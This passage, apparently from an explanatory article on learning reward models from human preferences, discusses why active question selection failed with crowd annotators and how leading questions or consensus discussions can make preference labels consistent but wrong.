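When the answers came from crowds of real people, none of the five methods did better with selected questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the answers came from many people with different preferences, while their methods assume a single annotator.

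The example of the robot's speed shows how that could happen. If half the annotators like speed and half like slowness, the faster option wins about half the time. One answer moves the odds to 9 to 1, and the next may move them back to even. Another question of the same kind would then still be expected to provide 0.53 bits of information, so the algorithm keeps selecting questions about speed, while random selection moves on to other features. Zhou and Biyik did not test this explanation by training on one person's answers at a time. Real answers may also have been noisier than the simulated ones or followed a different preference model.

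Better predictions of people's answers also did not lead to better behaviour in this study. With simulated answers, the five methods' reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A question can make answers more consistent by steering people toward a particular answer. Suppose annotators prefer chatbot reply A to the longer reply B and choose A 73 times in 100. If asked twice, they would give the same answer 61% of the time. If the question becomes "Which reply is more thorough?", they might choose B 90 times in 100 and repeat themselves 82% of the time. A reward model fitted to these more consistent answers would rank B above A, even though the annotators prefer A.

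Agreement between people has the same weakness. For *EditScore* (2025), a reward model for edited images, annotators discussed their rankings before settling on one. Full agreement rose by 12% on one criterion compared with independent labelling, which the researchers interpret as less noise. But people who talk until they agree will agree more often even if one of them just gives in. The rankings of one pair of annotators also matched the majority of a larger group of experts more than 97% of the time, which is better evidence, provided that the others judged independently.

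The explanations that Merker and colleagues used could also be leading. A request to focus on the laptop implies that the laptop matters. Someone who didn't care about it might start choosing the path farther from it every time, and the robot would mistake their indifference for concern. The study could not reveal this because every participant was told to keep the cup away from the laptop.

An experimenter could check this by asking some people to focus on something that should not matter to them, such as the apple. If their answers then led to a large weight for the apple, the explanation would have created that preference.
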